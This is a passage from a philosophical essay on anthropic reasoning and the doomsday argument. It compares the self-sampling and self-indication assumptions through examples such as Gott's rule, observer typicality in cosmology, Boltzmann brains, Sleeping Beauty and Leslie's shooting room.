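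Gott thinks humanity is a good case for the rule because we have no data on other intelligent species. Sober asks why data on other species in general shouldn't count. Gott does compare us with mammals, whose species last 2 million years on average. He assumes that their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, like those of the excited atoms. On that assumption, a typical mammal species has a 95% chance of lasting between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. His rule gives humanity a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, and he finds the similarity sobering.

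The upper limits are similar, but the forecasts differ. Gott's rule gives humanity a 50% chance of ending within the next 200,000 years. For a mammal species with an exponentially distributed lifetime, the chance is less than 10%, and it would be the same if the species were 3 million years old.

Humans are hardly typical mammals, and our technology could make our future much longer or much shorter than theirs. But we still have evidence about how long humanity will last, even if we don't know how to weigh it. Brett Bellmore, in a comment on Weatherson's post, observed that we have an enormous amount of relevant information, from biology to rates of technological progress, and just don't know how to do the calculation. Someone in this position might still choose the 1/T prior as a rough starting point. The resulting 95% would then express that person's own uncertainty about humanity, and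 Gott's successes with shows and world leaders would not confirm it.

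## What takes the place of a random sample when the case is oneself?

A government that surveys a random sample of farms can calculate how often its estimates will be wrong, because it knows how it chose the farms. If the procedure breaks down, as the randomization apparently did in the Whitetop cloud-seeding experiment, the calculated error rate no longer applies.

SSA tells us to reason as if we had been chosen at random from all the humans who will ever live, although nobody made such a choice. In Bostrom's dungeon this seems harmless, because the prisoners know how many cells are blue and don't know the colour of their own. In the doomsday argument, however, we know our own birth rank, at least roughly, and don't know how many people there will be. To start the argument, we have to imagine that we haven't yet learned our rank, and ask how probable it was that we would have this one.

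### Blood types

Simpson thinks people constantly reason as if they were random samples. He doesn't know his blood type, but he puts his chance of being AB negative below 1%, because fewer than 1% of people are. His estimate is sensible even though nobody picked him at random from the world's population.

Simpson extends this to other planets in four steps. If you compare your hair colour, blood type and country of birth with world figures, you will probably find yourself mostly in large groups. Someone with amnesia should therefore expect her country of birth to be a populous one. If humans had settled other planets, she should reason the same way about her home planet. And if the inhabitants of those planets had evolved there independently, he sees no reason why her answer should change.

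Simpson offers this as a direct reply to the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), who wrote in *Are We Typical?* that no observational data support the assumption that we are typical of some class of observers. He says anyone can collect such data in a few minutes.

The data show that most people are ordinary in most respects, but only compared with people who have been counted. Nobody can check whether their date of birth is ordinary among all humans, because the later ones haven't been born. The first humans would also have found that their blood types and hair colours were common for their time, so finding the same about ourselves isn't evidence of whether we are early.

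The physicist Lee Smolin argues in *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* that we are both typical and atypical, depending on the group we compare ourselves with. Hartle and Srednicki give the example of all compact objects that weigh between 10 and 100 kilograms, among which humans are certainly not typical.

### One electron and ten million laboratories

Bostrom's more general argument is that without something like SSA we couldn't test theories of a very large universe at all. In a large enough universe, somebody will make each possible observation, whichever theory is true. Bostrom gives the example of brains that black holes emit by chance. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that ordinary mistakes are enough to cause the problem. Faulty equipment, noise, incompetence and fraud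 give almost any observation at least a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the observable universe may well contain more than a billion inhabited planets.

*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) illustrates the difficulty with a single measured quantity, the spin of an electron, which is always either up or down when measured. Suppose that, after certain interactions, theory 1 gives a one-in-a-million chance of up and theory 2 gives a one-in-a-million chance of down. Our laboratory finds up, which seems to settle the matter in favour of theory 2. But if our evidence is only that *at least one laboratory* found up, its strength depends on how many laboratories there are:

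| Laboratories | Chance of at least one "up" on theory 1 | Same chance on theory 2 | Factor in favour of theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 999,999 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | practically 100% | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | practically 100% | 1.6 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | practically 100% | 1.00005 |

With ten million laboratories, the result is almost worthless. It would even be a mistake to build a second laboratory, since each would weaken the other's evidence. If our evidence is instead that *this* laboratory found "up", and we assume it is typical, the factor is 999,999 however many others there are.

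*Boltzmann babies* admits there is no direct evidence for the assumption, but argues that scientists could hardly have been so successful if it were wrong. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) similarly holds that inquiry has to begin by assuming that repeated measurements are typical of the thing measured. The assumption is justified by its use, though it could still be false. The paper compares the strongest assumptions of this kind to the regulative principles of Peirce, who based the logic of probability partly on a hope.

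This is a good argument for trusting measurements, but the doomsday argument needs much stronger assumptions. Neal observes that the reference class in Bostrom's argument only has to be a bit larger than the set of observers with exactly one's own memories. For the electron, the class of laboratories that carry out this measurement is enough, and it need not include people in the Stone Age or the distant future. Each theory also gives the probability that any given laboratory will get a misleading result, but no physical theory implies that a person is equally likely to have each birth rank.

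The same difference weakens an example from Garriga and Vilenkin's *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007). They rightly note that a physicist who reports a measurement with a margin of error is treating her reading as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. But she can check the distribution by repeating the measurement, while we can't repeat our births.

### Does it matter that the misled people exist?

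When a researcher runs a single significance test on a useless drug, a false positive is only a possibility. In a universe with ten million laboratories, some physicists actually get the misleading result, which may make their errors seem harder to dismiss.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Suppose a researcher tests a fair coin with ten tosses, each decided by a quantum event. On this view, some version of the researcher gets ten heads and concludes that the coin is biased. If that made the test worthless, we would have to settle the interpretation of quantum mechanics before we could trust any experiment with a random element.

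In *Typicality Defended*, the physicist Don Page (2007) thinks we may calculate as if we had been selected at random from all observers, although nobody selected us. He compares this to the many-worlds interpretation, in which no branch is selected but physicists can still calculate as if one were. Page jokingly calls calculating this way the "Copenhagen fallacy", after the older interpretation in which a measurement does select one outcome, but he thinks it may be legitimate.

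The existence of the misled people doesn't by itself weaken the evidence, but we still need a reason to treat proportions as probabilities. Suppose a quantum event has a 99% chance of triggering a detector, and both outcomes occur. Counting outcomes would give each a probability of one half. Quantum theory gives the correct weights, 99% and 1%, and experiments agree, although physicists and philosophers still argue about why the weights should guide anyone's expectations. No theory gives weights for people with different birth ranks. SSA assumes the weights are equal, and experiments can't check this assumption.

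### The people of Jupiter

Hartle and Srednicki tested the typicality assumption on two theories about Jupiter. Theory A predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber us, while theory B predicts that there are none. Suppose theory A predicts 1,000 jovians for every human. Somebody who reasons as if drawn at random from all intelligent beings in the solar system has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being human if theory A is true, and is certain to be human if theory B is true. Finding oneself human would then favor theory B over theory A by a factor of 1,001.

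Hartle and Srednicki find this absurd, and they call the mistake the *selection fallacy*. The factor would be right if somebody had picked one intelligent being from the solar system, with an equal chance for each, and told us that it was human. But noticing that one is human isn't a random draw of this kind. They point out that both of them are human. If each had been a separate random draw, we would have to square the factor, and their paper would be evidence against jovians by about a million to one.

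Christiaan Huygens argued in 1698 that the Earth was probably a typical planet, so the others should have inhabitants and a liquid that serves the same purpose as water. The failure of his prediction doesn't refute a probabilistic principle, but it shows how easily one can choose the wrong comparison.

Garriga and Vilenkin think that Hartle and Srednicki put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They hold that we should consider ourselves typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence that we are not. Some people who do this will guess wrongly, but "there will be more winners than losers". This is the usual defence of the doomsday argument, and it has the same weakness here, since the Noonday rule also produces more winners than losers.

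They reply to the Jupiter example that a theory which makes us atypical may still have a higher prior probability. If we adopt SIA, theory A starts with a 1,001-fold advantage, and the discovery that we are human exactly cancels it. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but adopting SIA also undoes the doomsday argument.

### Probabilities that add up to two

Page's main objection to Hartle and Srednicki is that a theory should be tested by the probabilities it gives for what *we* might see, which should add up to one. He imagines a universe with 1,000 regions, each with one observer. One observer sees result 1, and the other 999 see result 2. The probability that somebody sees result 1 is 100%, and so is the probability that somebody sees result 2, for a total of 200%. Page thinks this is the wrong kind of probability for testing a theory, because no observer sees both results. It seems natural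 to set the probabilities of what we might see at 0.1% for result 1 and 99.9% for result 2.

He warns that we would otherwise unfairly favor theories of enormous universes. A theory in which every possible observation occurs somewhere would predict our data with certainty, whatever the data were, and much of cosmology would stop being an observational science.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses only the fact that our data exist somewhere. But the requirement that probabilities add up to one doesn't determine their values, since 50% and 50% would also satisfy it. Page gets 0.1% and 99.9% by giving equal weight to each region, which he considers reasonable. Hartle and Srednicki wanted cosmologists to state that assumption openly.

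In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle made the assumption that we are typical part of what we test. A theory makes predictions only when combined with a *xerographic distribution*. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) explains that this distribution gives the probability that we are at each of the places where a member of our reference class exists. If we assume that we are typical, the distribution is uniform. An improbable observation counts against the combination of the theory and the distribution, so we may be able to keep the theory by changing the distribution.

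Cosmologists faced this choice with the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space that makes the universe's expansion speed up. Garriga and Vilenkin describe a simplified version of a prediction that several physicists made before anyone had measured the constant. In the mid-1990s, astronomers knew that the constant was at most about four times the density of matter. If a typical observer is equally likely to find any value up to that limit, the chance of finding one above 0.2 times the density of matter is 95%. Soon afterwards, astronomers measured the constant at a little over twice the density of matter.

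This prediction succeeded, which is more impressive than its wide range suggests, because many physicists had expected the constant to be exactly zero. But it was only one success, and it tested several assumptions together. *Anthropic reasoning in multiverse cosmology and string theory* points out that if such a prediction fails, we can always blame the typicality assumption and keep the theory.

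Somebody who expects humanity to have a long future could say the same about our birth rank. It would be improbable if we were typical of trillions of people, so perhaps we aren't typical. But changing that assumption affects Gott's rule less than one might hope. Benétreau-Dupin (2018) shows in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* that the rule still predicts a finite total if we assume that we were probably born early. Suppose we are sure that we belong to the first tenth of humanity, but have no idea where in that tenth. With the 1/N prior, we can then be 95% confident that the total is at most 200 times our rank, or 23.6 trillion people, instead of 20 times. Benétreau-Dupin concludes that the underlying mistake is to represent complete ignorance with a single prior, and he replaces it with a large family of conflicting priors.

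### Using everything one remembers

Neal thinks experiments can still provide evidence even if we don't assume that the observer is typical. His method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, uses everything a person knows, including every memory, except the fact that the memories are her own. Her evidence is then that *somebody* with exactly these memories exists.

If there are ten million laboratories, learning that at least one found spin up barely helps to decide between the theories. But a physicist who saw spin up also remembers the name of her first teacher, the colour of the laboratory door and what she had for breakfast. Suppose the chance that any given laboratory contains someone with all these other memories is 1 in 10³⁰. The chance that one of the ten million laboratories contains such a person and that she sees spin up is about 10⁻²³ on theory 2 and 10⁻²⁹ on theory 1. Her evidence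 again favours theory 2 by a factor of about a million.

Neal's method gives no such support to the doomsday argument. Somebody with your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank, can exist in any history with at least that many births. The probability that she exists doesn't depend on how many people are born after her. The method therefore rules out any total number of births below your rank and leaves the relative probabilities of the other totals unchanged.

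Hartle and Srednicki also insist on using all our data, and one of their models shows when this gives the same answer as assuming that we are typical. A universe goes through 1,000 cycles, each either red or blue. In one theory all of them are red, and in another only ten are. We see red. If each cycle has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an observer, our evidence favours the all-red theory by a factor of about 100, just as if we had been put in a cycle at random. If each cycle has an even chance of containing an observer, an observer in a red cycle is almost certain to exist on both theories, and the evidence favours neither. In Neal's method, observers with your memories are rare in this sense, because hardly anyone is exactly like you.

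Neal illustrates the difference from SSA with a Himalayan village of about 100 people. The villagers learn from visitors that it is the highest permanent settlement in the world. They can't find out whether the world has a few million people or a few billion, and think both equally likely. The logic of the doomsday argument implies that they should favour the smaller figure by a factor of a thousand, since an altitude rank of about 100 would be a thousand times more probable if the population were smaller. Neal thinks this is clearly wrong. One village has to be the highest however many people live below it, so the villagers can't learn anything about the rest of the world from living there. Simpson would presumably accept the inference and count the villagers among the few people it misleads, as he does with somebody born in Antarctica.

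Neal's method has its own drawbacks. Like SIA, it favours theories with more observers. It also fails in a universe large enough to contain people who are identical except for the result they saw. Neal estimates that a brain could hold about 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe would contain at most about 10⁴² observers even if every star had an inhabited planet. Such near-duplicates are therefore no problem unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see.

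Many cosmologists think that it is. Garriga and Vilenkin assume an infinite universe containing infinitely many observers with exactly the same information. They propose that these observers form the ideal reference class, since nothing any of them knows could tell them apart. When they all measure the spin of an electron, the class splits into those who see up and those who see down, and the proportions give the probabilities. (Defining proportions among infinitely many observers is a separate problem, which they leave aside.)

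This is a much weaker assumption than that we are typical of all humans. It seems to be enough for science even in an infinite universe, where Neal's method isn't enough. It also doesn't support the doomsday argument, because everybody who shares all our information has the same birth rank as us. Garriga and Vilenkin allow wider classes as a practical substitute when we can't calculate with the ideal one.

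### A numbered ticket

In a recent online debate about the doomsday argument, one participant imagined a shop that gives customers numbered tickets, starting from 1 each day. A customer comes in a couple of hours after it opens and gets ticket 20. She doesn't know when it closes. Should the low number make her expect it to close soon? Another participant thought the number should make her favour the idea that the shop keeps ordinary hours over the idea that it never closes, as long as she doesn't count the same evidence twice by also using the rate at which customers arrive.

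The answer depends on how she came to be there. Suppose ten customers arrive every hour and the shop is open for either 8 or 24 hours, and so serves either 80 or 240 people a day. If somebody had picked one of the day's customers at random, that customer would be three times as likely to hold ticket 20 on the shorter day (1/80 against 1/240). But if she always shops two hours after opening, she would get ticket 20 either way, so she can't infer from it when the shop closes.

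The customer knows her own habits, so she can work out which case is closer to hers. Our position in history seems more like that of the regular shopper. Lampton (2019) argues in *Doomsday* that people could start to discuss the doomsday argument only after they had developed writing, mathematics and probability theory. Past events determined when that happened, so it would have happened at the same time whether humanity was going to last another century or another million years.

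A defender could correctly answer that SSA does not depend on causes, since it doesn't matter how the prisoners got into the dungeon. But the prisoners don't know the colour of their cells, while the customer has already read her ticket.

### From outside and from inside

Lacki holds that the doomsday argument can work for an outside observer and still fail when people apply it to themselves. Suppose a historian from another planet has an archive of every human life, doesn't know how many records it contains, and draws one at random. It belongs to the 118-billionth human. If she had thought the archive was equally likely to contain 200 billion records or 200 trillion, she should now favour the smaller number by 1,000 to 1, because her draw could have produced any record in the archive.

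The 118-billionth human can't treat her own existence as the result of that draw, because both histories contain a 118-billionth human, and she would know her rank in either. Lacki holds that facts about one's own position affect how much weight to give to different ways of assessing theories of the physical world, but don't directly constrain the theories themselves.

The distinction also explains why Gott's rule seemed so natural when he applied it to the Berlin Wall. He visited the Wall as an outsider, and the timing of his visit had little to do with how long it would last. When the rule is applied to humanity, he is an insider whose own birth is part of its history.

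Lacki also distrusts the self-applied argument because nothing limits it to birth ranks. If the reference class includes every possible kind of observer, SSA counts against any theory that adds other observers, including aliens and the inhabitants of distant galaxies. Taken to its extreme, it favours the theory that oneself is the only conscious being.

The argument also gives extreme odds, of more than 10⁴⁰ to 1, against some theories of very large populations. Suppose we discovered a civilization of that size, with only a one-in-a-billion chance that the data were fake or mistaken. The discovery would multiply the odds in the civilization's favour by about 10⁹, leaving them at 10³¹ to 1 against. We would have to conclude that the data were fake or mistaken. A defender can avoid this conclusion by choosing a narrower reference class, but then has to explain why that class should still include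 all future humans.

### Boltzmann brains

In the electron example, one laboratory in a million was misled, but some theories of the universe imply that nearly every observer is misled. A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles, with false memories, and soon falls apart. The physicist Sean Carroll calculates in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that a universe no older than ours is now would contain almost none of them. A universe that lasts long enough for its particles to run through every arrangement would contain about e^(10¹²²), vastly more than its ordinary observers.

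On a planet near a star, brains are far more likely to evolve than to form by chance. But in a universe that has run down to a uniform temperature, a single brain is much more likely to form by chance than a whole planet on which brains could evolve. Carroll compares such a brain's memories to a photograph of a birthday party that formed by chance, which wouldn't mean that there had been a party. Physicists disagree about whether our own universe will produce such brains. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that it may not, because empty space may settle into a state in which nothing happens.

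Suppose observations lead astronomers to a theory in which Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers, even among observers with exactly the same data. The theory implies that an astronomer with these data is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain, so her telescope probably never existed and she has no reason to believe the theory. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*. They might be true, but they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". He thinks we should reject them for that reason, even without evidence against them.

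Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that the theories are unstable but thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out. He had argued earlier that the probabilities a theory assigns to observations must add up to one, so a theory that predicts a huge number of other observations makes ours improbable. Most Boltzmann brains would presumably experience a jumble rather than a world with consistent laws. Hartle and Srednicki would reply that observers with different data are irrelevant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the argument would be very powerful, since it could rule out theories that agree with every experiment.

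A high error rate alone doesn't explain the instability. Suppose someone at the clinic replaces some of the test results with coin tosses. Before that, a positive result multiplied the odds of having the condition by 18.

| Share of results replaced by coin tosses | Factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 99% | 1.02 |
| All | 1 |

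The evidence gets steadily weaker, but it doesn't disappear until every result is random. A yes-or-no test that was wrong 95% of the time would be excellent if we knew this and reversed its answers. So a rule can be useful at almost any error rate if its users have another way to find out what the rate is. The clinic, for example, could send some samples to a different laboratory.

The astronomer's only evidence that most memories like hers are false comes from those memories, so if she discards them, she also loses her reason for discarding them. The doomsday argument doesn't undermine its own evidence in this way. Its 95% version implies that about one in twenty of the people who use it will be wrong, but that gives nobody a reason to distrust the population figures it starts from.

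*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the problem doesn't depend on how many Boltzmann brains there are. Without some initial preference for orderly explanations, we would have to conclude that we were probably Boltzmann brains even in a universe that contained none, because the evidence alone would give us no reason to think our memories reliable. With a suitable preference, observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains will still consider themselves ordinary and make ordinary predictions. If this is right, the astronomer can keep her theory and still trust her observations. But she can't defend her trust in her memories by saying that most observers with memories like hers are right, because according to her theory most of them are wrong.

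## Should errors be counted by person or by possible world?

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, then creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, each alone in an identical room. They all know this, and each has to guess how the coin landed. They all follow the rule of guessing tails.

In 1,000 runs of the machine, we should expect 500 heads and 500 tails. The rule is wrong in the heads runs, so its error rate is 50% if we count runs. But the heads runs contain only 500 of the 5,500 people, so its error rate is about 9% if we count people.

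This difference arises because the machine creates ten times as many guessers when "tails" is the right answer, so the right guesses come in large batches and the wrong ones in small batches. Shared errors alone don't cause it. A laboratory that gets all its test kits from one factory also has shared errors, but it does the same number of tests whether the calibration is good or bad.

SSA matches the count of runs. Both outcomes produce at least one observer, so under SSA someone who knows only that she exists should still give tails a probability of 50%. SIA matches the count of people. It multiplies the odds of tails by ten, because tails produces ten times as many observers, and this raises the probability of tails to 10/11.

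### Adding up errors or averaging them

Philosophers usually call this puzzle the *Sleeping Beauty problem*. A woman goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday without knowing what day it is. If a coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, she takes a drug that makes her forget Monday, and she wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say 1/2 and "thirders" say 1/3. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that long-run frequencies can't settle this, because halfers are right if we count the experiments in which her answer is correct, and thirders are right if we count the occasions on which it is.

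The same thing happens if people state probabilities instead of guessing. Suppose each person the machine creates states a probability for tails and receives a penalty equal to the square of the error. An answer of 0.9 then receives a penalty of 0.01 on tails and 0.81 on heads. If we average the penalties within each run, the best answer is 50%. If we add up everybody's penalties, a tails run counts ten times as much as a heads run, and the best answer is 10/11.

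Armstrong turns the question into a purchase. Suppose the machine offers each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, at a price of £x. On tails, ten people gain 1 − x each, and on heads one person loses x. The expected total gain is

½ × 10(1 − x) − ½ × x

which is positive if the price is below 10/11 of a pound, or about 91p. The expected *average* gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive only below 50p. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one waking or two, the two limits are 67p and 50p.

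Armstrong thinks the right price depends on what the buyer cares about. Someone who wants to raise as much money as possible for a charity should pay up to 91p, because on tails all ten people will buy a coupon and the charity will get ten payments. Someone who cares about the average welfare of the people in the rooms should stop at 50p. If her average also includes 90 people elsewhere who take no part, her limit rises to about 90p. SSA has much the same problem with reference classes, where including more observers also changes the answer.

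Even a selfish buyer's maximum price depends on whom she counts as herself. If the coin lands heads, someone exactly like her might exist in her place. By Armstrong's reasoning, she should pay at most 50p if she counts that person as herself and at most 91p if she doesn't.

He concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases and that we should work out decisions directly. We can reject that conclusion and still accept that a bet won't show whether SSA or SIA is right, because each fits a sensible aim.

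### Two hundred billion people or two hundred trillion

The people in the rooms know only that they exist, whereas people in the Carter–Leslie argument also know their birth rank. *The Doomsday Argument* considers an example with only two possible totals, 200 billion humans and 200 trillion, and a prior probability of 5% for the smaller one, or odds of 1 to 19. Our rank is in the tens of billions, which is possible under either total. Given SSA, that rank is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

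SIA adds an earlier step, in which a person updates on the fact that they exist. The larger history contains 1,000 times as many people, so this step cuts the odds of the smaller total to 1 to 19,000. Learning their rank then brings the odds back to 1 to 19.

| Probability of the smaller total | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering oneself | 5% | 5% |
| Given that one exists | 5% | 0.005% |
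| Given one's birth rank as well | 98% | 5% |

To see how each figure relates to an error rate, imagine 2,000 equally likely histories, 100 of them small and 1,900 large. Only one is real, and the others stand for ways things might have gone. A doomsayer's rule is to say "small" if one is among the first 200 billion people and "large" otherwise. An optimist's rule is to say "large" whatever one's rank. (People born after the first 200 billion know that their history is large, so the optimist's rule is silly in small histories only.)

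| | Doomsayer's rule | Optimist's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are wrong in a small history | 0% | 100% |
| Share of people who are wrong in a large history | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average of these shares over all 2,000 histories | 0.095% | 5% |
| People who are wrong in all 2,000 histories | 380 trillion | 20 trillion |

The doomsayer's rule is much better if we average the share of errors in each history, and much worse if we add up the people who are wrong. An early human should give the smaller total a probability of 98% to minimise the average penalty, but 5% to minimise the sum of penalties.

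We could also count only people with our own rank. Each history has one 60-billionth person, so there are 2,000 such people, and 100 of them live in small histories. Counting by person or by history gives the same error rate, 5%. Since people know their rank, they seem to have reason to use this conditional error rate, which favours SIA's answer. But a defender of SSA can reply that 1,999 of these people don't exist, so counting them is misleading.

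The size of the doomsday shift also depends on the prior. Korb and Oliver tried a prior that treats every total up to 2,048 billion as equally likely. With that prior, the expected total for the 60-billionth person falls by nearly half, from about 1,054 billion before the argument to about 562 billion after it. This is much less dramatic than a jump from 5% to 98%.

### When the other civilisations are real

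We calculate the positive predictive value of a medical test by counting real people who got the same result. We can do the same for early birth ranks if we suppose that all 2,000 histories exist, as civilisations on different planets. We know that 100 are small and 1,900 are large, but not which kind ours is.

Every civilisation has 200 billion people with an early rank, which makes 400 trillion in all. Of these, 20 trillion, or 5%, live in small civilisations. So if everybody with an early rank concludes that their civilisation is small, 95% of them are wrong.

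An early rank still multiplies the odds of living in a small civilisation by 1,000, but those odds start at 1 to 19,000 rather than 1 to 19, because only 20 trillion of the 380,020 trillion people in all the civilisations live in small ones. The calculation that gives 98% combines the base rate for *civilisations* with a likelihood for *people*. A doctor would make a similar mistake if she used the share of hospitals that specialise in a disease as the share of patients who have it.

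*Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* therefore requires anyone applying SSA to include every observer who belongs in the reference class. It calls this the *no-outsider requirement* and credits the underlying point to Dennis Dieks, who made it in 1992. Leslie rejects the requirement.

In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page proved the general result and illustrated it with two roads. Suppose one road has 10 houses and the other has 1,000, and somebody picks a house at random from all 1,010. The house is probably on the longer road. If we then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house.

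Kopf and colleagues distinguish two things a prior might describe, the probability that a history of a given length occurs and the probability of finding oneself in such a history. They don't claim to have shown that the doomsday argument is wrong. If the 5% is the probability of finding oneself in a small history, the shift to 98% is correct. But our estimates of the risk from war or asteroids seem to be about which history occurs, and if we start from those, the argument gives us no reason to revise them.

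The no-outsider requirement doesn't block the doomsday argument if we merely suspect that other civilisations exist. *Invalid Objections* points out that we would also need to know what share of them are small. If we don't, then under SSA our early rank is evidence that small civilisations are common. For example, we might think it equally likely that 5% of civilisations are small and that 95% are. If 5% are small, about one person in 950 has an early rank, and if 95% are, about one in 51 does. Our rank therefore favours the 95% figure by nearly 19 to 1, which raises the probability that our own civilisation is small from 50% to about 90%.

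The physicist Ken Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on distant beings who can't affect us, and he counts this against SSA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000). Bostrom answers that these beings affect only how confident we should be that a disaster will happen, not its physical chance. We constantly learn about distant places from nearby evidence, so it shouldn't surprise us that we can also use distant evidence to learn about our own future. This seems to answer the charge of strangeness. But someone who accepts SSA could completely change their estimate of the risk after counting the beings in other galaxies.

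### Two ways to recruit the same people

Olum also describes two experiments in which the disputed probabilities become error rates that participants could check. In both, an experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 people if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to estimate the probability that the coin landed heads.

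In the first experiment, she draws the participants at random from a very large pool that includes you. You are 100 times as likely to take part on tails, but only 1 in 100 of the participants on tails gets one of the first ten rooms. These effects cancel, so if you are in one of those rooms, heads has a probability of 50%. In the second experiment, she promises to include you however the coin lands, and assigns your room at random. If you took part 2,000 times, you would be in the first ten rooms in all 1,000 of the heads runs and in about ten of the tails runs, so guessing heads from one of those rooms would be right 99% of the time.

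SIA treats our existence as if we had been selected from the pool, and SSA treats it as if the promise had been kept. Olum objects that the experimenter can't make this promise to everybody. On tails there are 1,000 people in the rooms, and at least 990 of them would have had no place on heads. Each of us would have to believe that our own existence was guaranteed but most other people's was not.

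Leslie objects to the pool because, as Kopf and colleagues quote him, we shouldn't think of ourselves as having been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", whose hopes would be better if there were more bodies. This is a fair complaint about the picture, but SIA and SSA are rules for assigning probabilities, and the physical procedures they resemble never took place. SIA's supporters don't need to believe in souls, just as SSA's supporters don't need to believe that anybody drew us from an urn.

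Olum makes a stronger argument by supposing that God tosses the coin many times and creates a real batch of people after each toss. About half of the people in the first ten rooms would then belong to small batches. Leslie agrees that the doomsday reasoning would fail in that case. But for a single toss he still recommends 99% confidence that the batch is small, and says "we must reject the intuition" that probabilities should match the bets that win most over endless repetitions.

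That reply is consistent, but it creates a problem for anybody who defends the doomsday argument by comparing it to a statistical test. People accept the errors of a significance test because they know how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. Leslie has to set that standard aside in the case where it would lead to a different answer from his.

### The shooting room

Leslie invented a case in which counting by person and counting by possible world give very different answers. One person enters a room, and an executioner throws two dice. On a double six, the person dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves safely, and nine new people enter for the next throw. If they survive, 90 people follow, then 900, and so on until a double six kills whoever is in the room. The last group makes up 90% of everybody who has entered, or 100% if the game ends on the first throw. Yet everyone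 who enters faces a single throw of fair dice, with a 1 in 36 chance of death.

Both figures are calculated correctly. To compare them, suppose the executioner gives up after 200 safe throws and lets the last group go. Only about one game in 280 ends this way, so the share of players who die, averaged over games, is still about 90%. But these games are so large that they contain about 97% of all players across all games. If we count all players together instead of averaging over games, 1 in 36 die.

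Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) argue in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* that, even with independent cases, we can expect frequencies to match individual probabilities only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results so far. This condition matters in ordinary statistics too. Drug trials can break it, since doctors have an ethical duty to continue a treatment that seems to help and to stop one that doesn't.

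Somebody who enters the room should surely put her chance of dying at 1/36, but it is hard to get this answer from SSA. If we treat her as a random player from whichever game is real, her chance of dying is about 90%, so she would have to expect a double six from dice she knows are fair. Olum describes a similar problem for a gambler who will pay for space colonies if she wins her next throw, greatly increasing the number of people who ever live. The doomsday argument implies that she should think her dice are less likely to win than anybody else's.

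Leslie responds by asking whether the throw is truly undetermined. According to Hanson's *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996), Leslie accepted that doomsday reasoning wouldn't apply to somebody with the knowledge these players have, but denied that we have such knowledge about our own future. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), Leslie still allowed that the argument may not give a strongly pessimistic conclusion if the world is not deterministic.

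Hanson thought that the players should use 1/36 but that Leslie was confused about why. His criticism seems justified. If the executioner replaced the dice with a computer that generated random-looking numbers from a fixed formula, the outcome would be settled in advance. But a player who didn't know the formula would be in no more danger than before, and 1 in 36 players across many games, each limited to 200 throws, would still die.

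William Eckhardt (1997) replaced death with the loss of a $100 bet and argued that a player shouldn't consider herself typical until she has lost. Before the throw, she has about a 3% chance of joining the 90% who lose. McCutcheon (2018), in *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room*, agrees with that figure but objects to what Eckhardt seems to allow afterwards. Once the series is over, a player who hasn't heard her result may apparently put her chance of having lost at 90%. She knew from the start that the series would end and that she would then think this. It is odd for her not to believe something today if she can foresee that she will reasonably believe it tomorrow.

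Bartha and Hitchcock illustrate the same puzzle with a player called George and his mother, Tracy. Before the dice are rolled, George gives himself a 1/36 chance of dying. Tracy later hears that he took part and that the game has ended, but not whether he survived. The puzzle is whether she should think there is a 90% chance that he is dead, even though both of them had been certain that the game would end.

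Bartha and Hitchcock suppose that everyone has a secret number that fixes the order in which people enter. Ordinary probabilities can't be equal for infinitely many numbers and still add up to one, so Tracy must think George's number is more likely to be low than high. A low number makes it more likely that he entered before the last round. Bartha and Hitchcock proved that this always lowers her estimate from 90% to exactly 1/36.

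They also constructed an unusual kind of probability that does treat all the numbers equally. Under it, the mere fact that George entered is strong evidence that the game goes on forever. It cuts the chance that the game ends from practically 100% to 5/162, or about 3%. George's chance of dying is 90% of that, which is again 1/36. Tracy should put his chance of dying at 90%. Both are right, because she knows that the game ended and he doesn't.

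McCutcheon accepts neither version. If all the potential players have the same ordinary probabilities and favour low numbers, a bookmaker can offer each a bet that looks fair and be certain to profit from them as a group. The version with equal chances gives strange answers to other questions. For example, it puts the chance that George enters in the last safe round at 1 in 360, although this requires only a safe throw followed by a double six, which should have a chance of about 1 in 37.

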